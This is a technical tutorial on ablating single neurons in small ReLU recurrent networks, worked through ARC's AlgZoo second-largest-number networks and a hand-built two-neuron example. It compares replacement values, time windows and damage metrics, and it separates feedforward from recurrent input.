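# Single-neuron ablation in small recurrent networks: separating feedforward from recurrent input and avoiding dead-zone artefacts

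## The network, its two kinds of input, and what ablation is meant to show

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own internal state back into itself at every step. That state, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers, each the activity of one hidden neuron. Some RNNs have so few hidden neurons (two, four, or sixteen) that a researcher can hope to work out what each one contributes. A common way to try is ablation, also called lesion or knockout. The researcher replaces a neuron's activity, or one of its inputs, with a value that carries no information about the current sequence, then runs the network on its usual task and measures what it now gets wrong.

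Ablation is simple to carry out, but its results are easy to over-interpret. A hidden neuron in an RNN receives input from the current item and from the hidden state of the previous step. Removing the neuron removes the effect of both, so a drop in the score doesn't show which input mattered. Separating them requires the network's equations.

### The equations

A one-layer RNN of the kind at issue has two:

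    h_t = ReLU(W_hh h_(t-1) + W_hi x_t + b)
    logits = W_oh h_T

Here x_t is the item at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that item, and T is the last step. Steps start at zero, so a sequence of two numbers consists of x_0 and x_1, and T is 1. The hidden state is all zeros before the first item.

The input-to-hidden matrix W_hi sets how strongly the current item drives each hidden neuron. The hidden-to-hidden matrix W_hh sets how strongly each neuron's activity at one step drives every neuron's activity at the next, and the bias b adds a constant to each neuron. The network applies the same weights at every step. The hidden-to-output matrix W_oh acts only at the end, turning the final hidden state into logits, one score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the network's output. Because the output depends only on the final hidden state, any information the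 network uses from an early item must remain in the hidden state until step T.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function. It passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The quantity inside its brackets is the pre-activation, and for a single neuron i it is a plain sum:

    pre-activation of i = W_hi(i) x_t                      (feedforward input)
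                        + sum over j of W_hh(i, j) h_(t-1)(j)   (recurrent input)
                        + b(i)                             (bias)

The feedforward input comes from the current item of the sequence, and the recurrent input comes from the previous hidden state, including the neuron's own past value (the term where j = i). Up to this point the split is exact, so a researcher can delete one term without changing the others.

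After the ReLU, a neuron's feedforward and recurrent contributions can no longer be separated. Suppose a neuron gets a feedforward input of 2 and a recurrent input of −3. Its pre-activation is −1, so its output is 0, and there is no sensible way to divide that zero between the two inputs. The neuron is in its dead zone, the range of negative pre-activations where the output is always zero.

Feedforward input comes from the present item, and recurrent input comes from past items through the hidden state. Both come from the data, since without biases everything in the hidden state began as an earlier item's feedforward input. The distinction applies one step at a time, so a number that enters a neuron as feedforward input at step 3 can return at step 4 as recurrent input to the same neuron or to others.

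### A neuron's row and its column

W_hh(i, j) is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. Row i therefore holds the weights of all connections to neuron i from the hidden neurons, and column i holds the weights of all its connections to them. The diagonal entry W_hh(i, i), the weight of the neuron's connection to itself, is in both. Neuron i also has an incoming weight in W_hi and a column of outgoing weights in W_oh.

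Zeroing row i shows what neuron i does without information from the past. Zeroing column i shows how the hidden neurons, including neuron i, behave without neuron i's past activity, while the output layer can still use its final value. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) made the second kind of cut in networks that find a reward by tracking location from speed signals. In one test they zeroed a single neuron's recurrent outputs but kept its connections to the output layer. In another they zeroed the neuron's entry in h_t, which stops everything it sends to the hidden neurons and the output layer. Isolating the effect of what the neuron receives requires zeroing its row, which neither test did.

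### Finding the second-largest number

It helps to work with a task that has an indisputable right answer and networks small enough to check by hand. *AlgZoo* provides both. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, released this collection of tiny trained networks in January 2026. The family of networks ARC has studied longest must find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.7, the answer is position 3, counting from zero. A network that reads the numbers once, in order, has to keep some information about the two largest numbers so far and their positions.

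ARC discusses three of these networks, all one-layer ReLU RNNs with the equations above and no biases. The accuracies are for sequences of numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Accuracy | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 1 error in 13,000 | 50% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 33% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 10% |

Each network's parameter count is the total number of weights in its three matrices. The largest network has 432, with 16 in W_hi, 256 in W_hh and 160 in W_oh. ARC believes it fully understands the smallest network and more or less understands the middle one. It has not managed to understand the largest, despite substantial effort. ARC's standard is demanding, since an explanation must make it possible to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on samples.

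For two numbers, ARC also gives a set of weights, chosen by hand, that never fails:

    W_hi = (1, -1)
    W_hh = ((-1, 1), (1, -1))
    W_oh = ((1, -1), (-1, 1))

At step 0 there is no recurrent input, so the two neurons, A and B, have activities ReLU(x_0) and ReLU(−x_0) respectively. The sign of the first number, x_0, determines which neuron has activity |x_0| and which has activity zero.

At step 1, A's feedforward input is x_1. Its recurrent input is −ReLU(x_0) + ReLU(−x_0), and this always equals −x_0, whether x_0 is positive or negative. B gets the same two quantities with the signs reversed. The final state is therefore

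    A = ReLU(x_1 - x_0)
    B = ReLU(x_0 - x_1)

The logit for position 0 is A − B, which equals x_1 − x_0, and the logit for position 1 is x_0 − x_1. The network therefore picks the position of the smaller number, which is the second-largest of the two, except in an exact tie, which has no answer. For example, if x_0 = 0.5 and x_1 = 2, A ends at 1.5 and B ends at 0, so the logits are 1.5 and −1.5 and the network picks position 0.

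Two features of this network matter for ablation. At step 1, the recurrent input carries only the first number (up to sign), and the feedforward input carries only the second. Both neurons also change roles between steps. Neuron A, for example, stores the positive part of a number at step 0 and the result of a comparison at step 1.

The trained 10-parameter network is a slightly imperfect version of the same design. To show this, ARC first rescales the neurons. Since ReLU(cz) equals c times ReLU(z) for any positive c, doubling everything a neuron receives from elsewhere and halving everything it sends elsewhere, while leaving its connection to itself unchanged, does not change the network's outputs. Large incoming weights or high activity alone are therefore not evidence that a neuron is important. After rescaling, every weight has the same sign as in the hand-built network. The remaining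 errors arise because the network's effective weights on x_0 and x_1 differ by about one part in 2,048 in the regions where the difference matters.

The 432-parameter network is harder to understand, but ARC found approximate formulas for five of its sixteen neurons, and these illustrate what the rows and columns do. Neuron 2 has an input weight of roughly zero, so it depends only on recurrent input. Its row contains +1 from itself and +1 from neuron 4. Neuron 4 has an input weight of +1, and its row contains −1 from neuron 2 and −1 from itself. Let M be the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. The activities of neurons 2 and 4 add up to M after every step. When a new number x arrives, neuron 2 takes the value M and neuron 4 takes the value ReLU(x − M), the amount by which x exceeds M, if any. Their sum is then the new value of M.

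Neuron 2's column is quite unlike its row. The neuron sends +1 to itself and to neurons 1, 6 and 7, and −1 to neuron 4. Neuron 7 holds how far the current number falls below the running maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 hold nearly the same quantity, but neuron 6 leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These quantities are useful for the task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number is the largest and the lowered maximum is the second largest. Most of the other eleven neurons have denser connections, and ARC has no comparable account of them.

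### From damage to function

The idea of learning what a part does by destroying it comes from brain research. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) traces the deliberate removal of brain tissue back to Jean Pierre Flourens in the 1820s. Later that century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked specific losses of language to the location of brain damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known modern case, the patient H.M., who lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred from studying him that the hippocampus is crucial to acquiring memories.

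Allen Newell brought the word "ablation" to technical systems in the 1970s. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* that it now covers two activities. Most ablation studies in machine learning remove a component, usually before training, to justify a new design. A smaller line of work, which they credit to Richard Meyes and colleagues, disables parts of a trained network to find out how it works. Single-neuron ablation belongs to this smaller line of work, and the network is not retrained afterwards.

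When removing neuron i harms performance on X, the usual inference is that neuron i does X. This inference is appealing because it starts from the result of an intervention. A researcher who only records the neuron and finds that its activity rises and falls with X has a correlation, and the neuron might have no influence on the answer.

In patients, even the first half of the inference is shaky. Stroke damage doesn't follow the borders between brain areas, the patient may have had other problems beforehand, the brain reorganises itself afterwards, and surgery can sever fibres that were only passing through. None of these problems arises in an RNN, where the researcher can change exactly one number, run the intact and damaged networks on the same sequences, and then undo the damage. The first half of the inference can therefore be about as secure as an experimental finding can be, provided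 the replacement value was sensible.

Genon and colleagues distinguish between a brain region's behavioural function, such as episodic memory, and the operation it computes, which contributes to many behaviours and which nobody observes directly. The same distinction applies to a sixteen-neuron network. Accuracy after removing neuron 4 measures how well the network still finds second-largest numbers, whereas neuron 4 itself computes the margin by which a new number exceeds the previous largest. Even a very precise accuracy score might not reveal that computation.

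In the comments under ARC's post, one reader interpreting the 432-parameter network reported that almost all ablations hurt its accuracy "dramatically", and concluded that the network uses all its neurons. That conclusion is fair, but when almost every ablation causes a large drop in accuracy, the size of the drop does little to distinguish one neuron from another. To sort the neurons into kinds, including "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", the reader used their behaviour and the recurrent weights.

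Ablation can show what a neuron does, and not just that it matters, only if the damage is selective. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms task 1 and spares task 2, while removing another part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls this the gold standard and applies it to RNNs, though it also argues that single neurons are often the wrong parts to remove. Any label of "specialised" or "shared" depends on this kind of comparison. If a network has only one task, the comparison has to be between portions of that task. The second-largest problem can be divided by whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest, and the same reader noticed that the 432-parameter network seems to encode its answer differently in these two cases. In the two-neuron network,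 x_1 is larger in the first case and x_0 is larger in the second.

Ablating a single input calls for a narrower inference: if cutting neuron i's recurrent input harms X, then neuron i uses the past to do X. For the hand-built network, the correct answer is known in advance. At step 1, neuron A compares x_1, which arrives as feedforward input, with x_0, which arrives as recurrent input, so it needs both inputs. An ablation procedure that gives any other result for neuron A is faulty.

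## Removing a whole neuron: replacement value, time steps and measure of damage

The simplest ablation experiment is a sweep, in which the researcher removes each hidden neuron in turn and compares the damage:

1. Run the intact network on a set of test sequences and record its score, the baseline.
2. Replace one neuron's activity with a value that doesn't depend on the sequence.
3. Run the damaged network on the same test sequences and record the change in the score.
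4. Restore the neuron and repeat with the next one.
5. Rank the neurons by the change.

candle-mi, an open-source Rust library for interpreting neural networks, includes this sweep for the AlgZoo RNNs. It sets one neuron to zero at every time step, measures accuracy, and lists the most damaging removals first. For the sixteen-neuron network, the whole sweep takes seventeen runs over the test set.

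Both runs should use the same sequences. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, its measured accuracy on 10,000 random sequences has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so two separate samples will typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance. Reusing the sequences cancels most of this noise and lets the researcher list exactly which answers changed.

Setting a neuron to zero at every step is equivalent to editing the weights. Neuron i's activity appears in only two places in the network's equations:

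    pre-activation of j at step t = ... + W_hh(j, i) h_(t-1)(i) + ...
    logit k                       = ... + W_oh(k, i) h_T(i) + ...

Setting h(i) to zero deletes both terms for every j and k, and so does setting column i of W_hh and column i of W_oh to zero. With the edited weights, the network still computes a value for neuron i, but nothing uses it, so both methods give identical logits. Running both and comparing the logits is a good test of the ablation code.

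Holding neuron i at a nonzero constant a removes the same information as holding it at zero, but it also adds a × W_hh(j, i) to the input of each hidden neuron j from the second step on, and a × W_oh(k, i) to each logit k. The choice of constant therefore amounts to a choice of biases. In a purely linear network, these would only shift the logits by a constant, but in a ReLU network they can also switch other neurons on or off.

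*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the outcome of an intervention depends on choices that researchers often leave implicit, including the replacement value and the metric. In an RNN, researchers also choose the time steps at which to intervene.

### What to put in the neuron's place

The usual way to remove a neuron is to set its activity to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies language models, argues that this choice is arbitrary because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The objection is weaker for a ReLU neuron, whose activity can't fall below zero and is often exactly zero. In the hand-built two-neuron network, for instance, each neuron ends at zero on half of all sequences. But a ReLU neuron can also be active all the time. If its activity always lies between 4 and 5, the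 rest of the network may rely on the constant part as a kind of bias, and zeroing the neuron removes this constant part as well as the variation.

According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zero ablation removes both a component's average and its variation around that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. For the neuron whose activation stays between 4 and 5, the mean is about 4.5, which is a sensible replacement. But for a neuron that is silent half the time and near 2 otherwise, the mean is about 1, a value it hardly ever takes.

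In an RNN, a neuron's mean activation also differs between time steps. In the hand-built network with standard Gaussian inputs, each neuron averages 0.40 after the first number and 0.56 after the second. Replacing the activation with each step's own mean preserves this average time course, while using a single mean for all steps also removes it. This matters if the network uses the neuron to track its position in the sequence.

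Resampling replaces the neuron's activity with its activity from another, randomly chosen sequence. This preserves the distribution of the neuron's values, including how often it is silent, but breaks their link to the current sequence. Copying all the time steps from one donor sequence, rather than drawing a new donor at each step, also keeps the values consistent with each other over time. Because the result depends on the draw, the researcher has to average over many donors.

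Every resampled value is one the neuron really takes, but it may be impossible in combination with the other neurons' current values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such impossible combinations normally exist. Suppose the states of a two-neuron network fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from its centre, are both normal states, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), outside the disc. With enough swaps, you can also leave any other shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one neuron can occur with any value of the others.

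The hand-built network's states are far from forming such a box, because at most one of its two neurons is active after any step. On the sequence −0.5, −2, neuron A ends at 0 and neuron B at 1.5, and the network correctly picks position 1. Replacing A's final value with 2, copied from another sequence, makes both neurons active, which never happens normally. The logits become 0.5 and −0.5, so the network picks position 0. Mean ablation also produces states with both neurons active.

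Zero ablation avoids that problem here but causes another. Normally, A is silent after the first number only if that number was not positive. If the researcher zeroes A, a positive first number leaves both A and B silent, which is the same state that a first number of zero produces. The network therefore treats every positive first number as zero.

Li and Janson (2024) call these effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the network respond as it would to a different input or puts it into an incoherent state that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures how much the network needs the component, but an ordinary ablation score includes both effects.

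Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, measured against the intact model's outputs rather than the correct answers. No input-independent replacement does less damage. To see why, let g(a) be the average loss when the neuron is held at a. Zero and mean ablation each give g at one value, and resampling gives an average of g over many values, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. Since the best constant also contains no information about the input, any damage another replacement does beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

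The choice of replacement value can make a large difference. Li and Janson tested the language model GPT-2 small on sentences where it must work out which of two people received something. For the median component (an attention head or a whole feedforward block), the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which copies the component's value from a matched sentence with different names. Optimal ablation ranked the components most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

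For large models, Li and Janson search for the best constants by gradient descent, starting from the mean. In a small RNN the search covers only one number, or one per time step, so a researcher can try a range of constants and plot the damage against the value. It is best to choose the constant on one set of sequences and measure the damage on another. Even with optimal ablation, the best constant for one part of a task may not be the best for another, and it may not leave the network in a normal state.

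In larger models, no single replacement value has done best in every comparison. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed randomly chosen halves of the attention neurons in several models. Before ablation, the language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 51.3% with each removed neuron set to its most common value, 49.7% with mean ablation, 48.0% with zero ablation, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with activity copied from random text. For a ReLU neuron that is often silent, the most common value is zero, so the first method would be the same as zero ablation.

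*Beyond Importance* (2026) also describes mean ablation as gentler than zero ablation, though both methods ranked the same component first in its tests on GPT-2 small. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the neurons most relevant to different kinds of task in a 32-billion-parameter model and found neither method consistently gentler. For one kind of task, accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points with mean ablation and 8.5 with zero ablation. For another, it fell by 8.0 points with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) chose zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results.

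The choice of replacement value can also affect which components look important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well the damage from single ablations identifies attention heads that act as backups for others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation. All these models are transformers, and few of the components had ReLU outputs, so the numbers don't apply to small RNNs. But repeating the sweep of a sixteen-neuron network with a different replacement value takes very little compute, and a ranking that changes between sweeps can't yet be attributed to the neurons alone.

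A researcher can also check whether an ablation has produced an abnormal state. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a Gaussian to a component's normal activity and measures how far the replacement lies from the mean, allowing for correlations between coordinates. By default it flags distances above 2. In a small ReLU network, this test can miss impossible states. In the hand-built network, the two neurons cannot both end at 1, yet the distance for that state, calculated from the true means and covariances, is only about 1.0. Measuring the distance to the nearest state in a large sample of normal states would reveal the problem, because at least one neuron is at zero in all of them.

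### Which time steps to ablate

Removing a neuron at every step shows whether the network needs it but not when, and it can disable other neurons as well. Neurons 2 and 4 of the 432-parameter network, which together track the largest number so far, illustrate this. The effects of removing either one follow from ARC's approximate formulas, in which neuron 2 holds the pair's sum from the previous step and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum.

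If neuron 4 is zero at every step, neuron 2 receives no input and stays at zero too, so the measured damage comes from losing both. If neuron 2 is zero at every step, neuron 4 stays active but no longer works normally, because it compares each number only with its own previous activity. Given the sequence 3, 2, 1, its activity is 3, then 0, then 1, as though the last number were a new maximum.

Zeroing neuron 4 at a single step has a more limited effect. It changes nothing unless the number at that step set a new maximum, because neuron 4 is otherwise already at zero. When there was a new maximum, the pair loses it. For example, if the sequence begins 1, 3, 2 and the researcher zeroes neuron 4 after the 3, the pair still holds 1 as the maximum, and 2 then registers as a new maximum. The error lasts until a number above 3 arrives, when the two neurons again add up to the correct maximum. Other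 neurons may have used the wrong value in the meantime.

For a small change, there is a general formula for how the effect spreads. Let d_k be a change to the hidden state after step k. By the last step it has become

    d_T = D_T W_hh D_(T-1) W_hh ... D_(k+1) W_hh d_k

Here D_t is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active at step t and a 0 for each silent one. Each factor D_t W_hh is the Jacobian of that step, the matrix of derivatives of the new hidden state with respect to the old one. The product may amplify the change, shrink it or remove it. For a ReLU network the formula is exact as long as the change doesn't switch any neuron on or off. Removing a strongly active neuron often switches some, so the formula is more useful for tracing how the damage spreads than for predicting its size.

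In some networks, removing a single neuron affects the whole network. A reservoir network is a large RNN with random connections in which training often adjusts only the output weights. Vincent-Lamarre, Lajoie and Thivierge (2015) reported in *Extreme sensitivity of reservoir computing to small network disruptions* that removing one neuron from a 1,000-neuron reservoir stopped it from reproducing a wave it had learned.

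Their fuller paper, *Driving reservoir models with oscillations* (2016), reports tests on three network designs, with five trained networks per design. They removed single neurons 1,000 times per network, each time setting the neuron's activity and all its connections to zero. Every network's average error was below 0.01 before removal, but afterwards the averages for the three designs were 0.79, 0.69 and 0.41, all more than half the amplitude of the target wave. Making the reservoir larger hardly helped, since removing one neuron out of 10,000 still gave an average error of 0.5.

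These reservoirs are chaotic and, once trained, generate the wave from their own activity without outside input, so nothing pulls a disturbed network back to its original path. The damage from single removals therefore doesn't show that each of the thousand neurons had an essential function. When Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues spread a comparable amount of change over all the connections, the networks performed much better. Networks driven by a layer of external oscillators were also robust to the removal of neurons. The AlgZoo networks are less exposed to this problem because they receive a new number at every step and stop after ten steps at most. Even so, if nearly every removal ruins their output, ablating for fewer steps is a sensible next experiment.

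Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, ablated at only one time step. They trained networks of 12 recurrent neurons to remember three facts, such as a moving block's size, direction and brightness, and to report them after a delay. They then set groups of neurons to zero at a single point after all the information had arrived, so that the ablation would not interfere with the processing of new inputs. Removing neurons that they had identified as carrying one fact harmed that fact more than the other two. They also found that information sometimes moves between neurons during the delay. In such a network, a neuron could be essential at one step and dispensable at the next. (Their neurons range from −1 to 1, so zero is the middle of the range, whereas for a ReLU neuron it is the bottom.)

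As a compromise between one step and all steps, the researcher can remove the neuron for a window of a few consecutive steps, then restore it. Repeating this with the window moved along the sequence gives a curve showing when the neuron matters. A narrow window shows the timing more precisely but can miss a neuron whose contribution builds up slowly, or whose lost value the network quickly recomputes.

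*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at ICML 2026, uses windowed ablations to test which neurons the behaviour depends on at a given time, and Jacobians to estimate which connections are effective at that time. In a ReLU network, both results can differ greatly from what one would infer from W_hh alone, because a connection to a silent neuron has no effect, however large its weight.

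On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the working circuits with high precision and was more robust than choosing neurons by correlation. The study also applied it to RNNs with brain-like wiring, trained on the Allen Institute's recordings from a visual task. There, model neurons representing VIP cells, a class of inhibitory cortical cells, were involved in processing unexpected stimuli, and some contributions were confined to particular times. The artificial tasks are stronger evidence for the method because the circuits it finds can be checked against the known mechanisms.

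*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* describes a similar method and gives an example of what timing adds. One of its networks had to store a value, switch it on command, and respond according to context. When the context changed, the circuit that held the memory stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reorganised. Removing neurons for the whole trial would not have shown this difference in timing.

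### How to measure the damage

Accuracy, the share of sequences that the network gets right, is easy to understand, but it changes only when the ablation changes which logit is highest. The logit margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest of the other logits, so it is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. It shrinks when damage weakens a correct answer, even if the answer stays correct. Cross-entropy loss, which the AlgZoo networks were trained to minimise, is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, computed from the logits.

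In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every number in a sequence doubles every logit but doesn't change the correct answer, so sequences with large, widely spaced numbers have a disproportionate effect on the mean margin. Loss is less sensitive to these sequences when the network's answer is correct, because it barely changes once the probability of the correct answer is close to 1.

Damage can be measured by the change in accuracy or by the number of sequences on which the intact and damaged networks disagree. The intact 432-parameter network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences, and an ablation may correct some of these errors while introducing others. The change in accuracy gives only the net effect, whereas the number of disagreements includes every sequence on which the ablation changed the network's answer.

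The hand-built two-neuron network shows how misleading accuracy can be. Suppose a researcher zeroes neuron A at both steps. B takes the value ReLU(−x_0) after the first number. After the second it takes the value

    B = ReLU(-x_1 - ReLU(-x_0)) = ReLU(min(x_0, 0) - x_1)

With A at zero, the logits are −B for position 0 and B for position 1. If B is positive, the network outputs position 1. If B is zero, both logits are zero and the positions tie.

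The probability of each case follows from geometry. For two independent standard Gaussian numbers, all directions in the plane of x_0 and x_1 are equally likely, so the probability of a wedge with its point at the origin is its angle divided by 360 degrees. The plane divides into three such wedges:

| Case | Angle | Probability | Correct position | Output without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 is negative and below x_0 | 135° | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |
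| x_1 is positive and below x_0 | 45° | 1/8 | 1 | tie |
| x_1 is above x_0 | 180° | 4/8 | 0 | tie |

The damaged network is right on three eighths of the sequences and tied on the other five eighths, so its accuracy depends heavily on how the code handles ties. Many functions for finding the largest entry return the first one when entries tie. Under that rule, every tie counts as an answer of position 0, which is correct for four of the five tied eighths. Accuracy without A is then 3/8 + 4/8, or 87.5%.

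If the researcher removes B instead, A ends at ReLU(x_1 − max(x_0, 0)). The network correctly picks position 0 when x_1 is positive and above x_0, which again has probability 3/8. All other sequences, with total probability 5/8, give ties. The code still resolves these to position 0, but that is now correct for only 1/8 of all sequences, so accuracy is 3/8 + 1/8, or 50%.

A and B are mirror images, since changing the signs of both inputs swaps their activities and also swaps the correct answer. A sweep that records only accuracy would still make B look essential and A fairly unimportant. This difference comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule, and resolving ties to the last position would reverse it. If the code breaks ties at random, half of them come out right, and both removals give 3/8 + 5/16, or 68.75%.

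The same reasoning gives the results for ablating at only one step. All the values in this table are derived from the equations:

| Steps at which the neuron is zero | Accuracy without A, ties to first position | Accuracy without B, ties to first position | Accuracy without either one, random ties | Mean logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Step 0 only | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 1.69 |
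| Step 1 only | 100% | 50% | 75% | 1.13 |
| Both | 87.5% | 50% | 68.75% | 0.56 |

"Without either one" means with A alone or B alone removed, which gives the same result. The most misleading entry is the 100% for removing A at step 1. The network's outputs are then tied whenever x_1 is larger than x_0, which is half the time, and the tie-breaking rule happens to give the right answer every time. The mean margin is the same for both neurons and falls to three quarters, one half and one quarter of its original value. The loss would also be the same for both neurons, at ln 2 (about 0.69) for every tied sequence.

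The problem also occurs in ARC's trained 10-parameter network. After rescaling, each neuron's connection to itself has a weight between −1 and 0, so zeroing either neuron at both steps leaves both logits at zero on between one half and five eighths of all sequences. Exact ties should be rarer in larger networks, where some other neuron is usually still active, but counting them takes one line of code.

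The ties also depend on using zero as the replacement. If A is held at a positive constant a at both steps, the network picks position 1 when x_1 is negative and below x_0, because B then ends above a, and position 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 87.5% with no ties, and holding B constant instead gives the same result. This is true whether the constant is 0.01 or 100, and neither neuron would ever reach 100 on ordinary inputs, so limited damage is no evidence that the network is in a normal state. Replacing either neuron's value with its mean at each step gives an accuracy of about 82%.

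## Removing only the feedforward or only the recurrent input

Removing neuron A from the hand-built two-neuron network lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 68.75% when ties break at random. To find out how much of this loss comes from each of A's two inputs, the researcher can cut one input at a time and leave A's outgoing connections alone.

Zeroing neuron i's entry in W_hi cuts its feedforward input, and zeroing row i of W_hh cuts its recurrent input. It is more flexible to put a switch, equal to 1 or 0, in front of each term of the pre-activation:

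    pre-activation of i = f × W_hi(i) x_t
                        + s × W_hh(i, i) h_(t-1)(i)
                        + r × sum over j ≠ i of W_hh(i, j) h_(t-1)(j)
                        + b(i)

Setting f to 0 at every step removes the feedforward input, and setting both s and r to 0 removes the recurrent input. The researcher can also use the switches to remove an input at only some steps, or to separate the effect of the neuron's own past from that of input from the other neurons. The ablation module of candle-mi removes whole neurons and pairs of neurons and has no such switches, but its accuracy function takes the network's weights as an argument, so a user can pass it edited weights.

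Removing the feedforward input tests whether a neuron needs direct access to the sequence. The neuron still receives information about earlier items from other neurons, one step late, but it can't respond to the last item. Removing the recurrent input tests whether the neuron needs information from earlier steps. Its activity becomes ReLU(W_hi(i) x_t + b(i)), which depends only on the current item.

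Removing a neuron's recurrent output is a different experiment from removing its recurrent input, even when the accuracies are close. Zeroing A's column of W_hh gives an accuracy of 87.5%, and zeroing its row gives 88.6%. With the column at zero, a positive first number never reaches B, and the network is wrong whenever x_0 > x_1 > 0. With the row at zero, B works normally but A loses the first number. The network is then wrong when both numbers are positive and x_0 lies between x_1 and twice x_1, and it ties when x_0 < x_1 < 0.

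### The four conditions

Neuron A's two inputs can each be present or absent, which gives four conditions to test. The hand-built network has no biases, so cutting both inputs leaves A at zero and must give the same result as removing A, which makes this condition a useful check on the code. The figures below follow from the equations, for standard Gaussian inputs and cuts at both steps.

| Condition | Final A | Final B | Wrong | Tied | Accuracy |
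|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | ReLU(x_1 − x_0) | ReLU(x_0 − x_1) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No feedforward input to A | ReLU(−x_0) | ReLU(min(x_0, 0) − x_1) | 5.1% | 25% | 82.4% |
| No recurrent input to A | ReLU(x_1) | ReLU(x_0 − x_1) | 5.1% | 12.5% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 0 | ReLU(min(x_0, 0) − x_1) | 0% | 62.5% | 68.75% |

In the second row, A has no feedforward input, so after the first number A is zero and B is ReLU(−x_0). At the next step A receives only B's value, so it ends at ReLU(−x_0). If both numbers are positive, both neurons end at zero and the network ties. This happens on a quarter of sequences and reduces the score by 12.5 points.

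If x_0 is negative, A ends at |x_0|. The network should pick position 1 whenever x_1 is below x_0, but B exceeds A only when x_1 is below 2x_0. The errors therefore fill the wedge between the lines x_1 = x_0 and x_1 = 2x_0, which are at 45° and 63.4° to the horizontal. The wedge spans 18.4°, or 5.1% of the full circle, so accuracy is 100 − 12.5 − 5.1 = 82.4%.

The recurrent cut produces a wedge of the same size between x_1 = x_0 and x_1 = x_0/2, this time where both numbers are positive. The cut also produces ties over one eighth of the plane, which lower accuracy by 6.25 points, leaving 88.6%.

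The feedforward cut alone therefore costs 17.6 points and the recurrent cut alone 11.4, a total of 29.0. Cutting both costs 31.25. The difference is the interaction:

    interaction = intact − no feedforward − no recurrent + neither
                = 100 − 82.4 − 88.6 + 68.75
                = −2.3 points (from unrounded values)

The interaction is zero when the joint loss equals the sum of the two separate losses, and negative when the joint loss is larger. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, define an interaction between any two elements of a system that reduces to this formula when the system has only two. They interpret a negative value as functional overlap, where each element contributes more once the other is gone. This is true here, as the feedforward input contributes 17.6 points when the recurrent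 input is present and 19.9 when it is absent.

The two inputs add in the pre-activation, but their effects on the output don't, because of the ReLU and the final choice of the highest logit. In this network, these steps disrupt additivity in two opposing ways.

When x_0 is negative and x_1 is positive, either input alone is enough to make A active and the answer right. For the sequence −1, 2, A ends at 3 in the intact network, at 1 without feedforward input and at 2 without recurrent input. The network ties only when both inputs are cut. This case covers a quarter of all sequences, so it adds 12.5 points to the loss from cutting both inputs but nothing to the loss from cutting either one alone.

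However, the outright errors caused by the single cuts add nothing to the joint loss. Given −1 and then −1.5, the network without A's feedforward input has A at 1 and B at 0.5, and wrongly picks position 0. Cutting the recurrent input as well silences A and makes the answer right again. The errors caused by the recurrent cut become ties when both inputs are cut, but the feedforward cut alone already caused ties on those sequences. These two wedges take 10.2 points off the 12.5, leaving 2.3. An interaction near zero is therefore poor evidence that two inputs work independently, because it may be the difference between two large effects.

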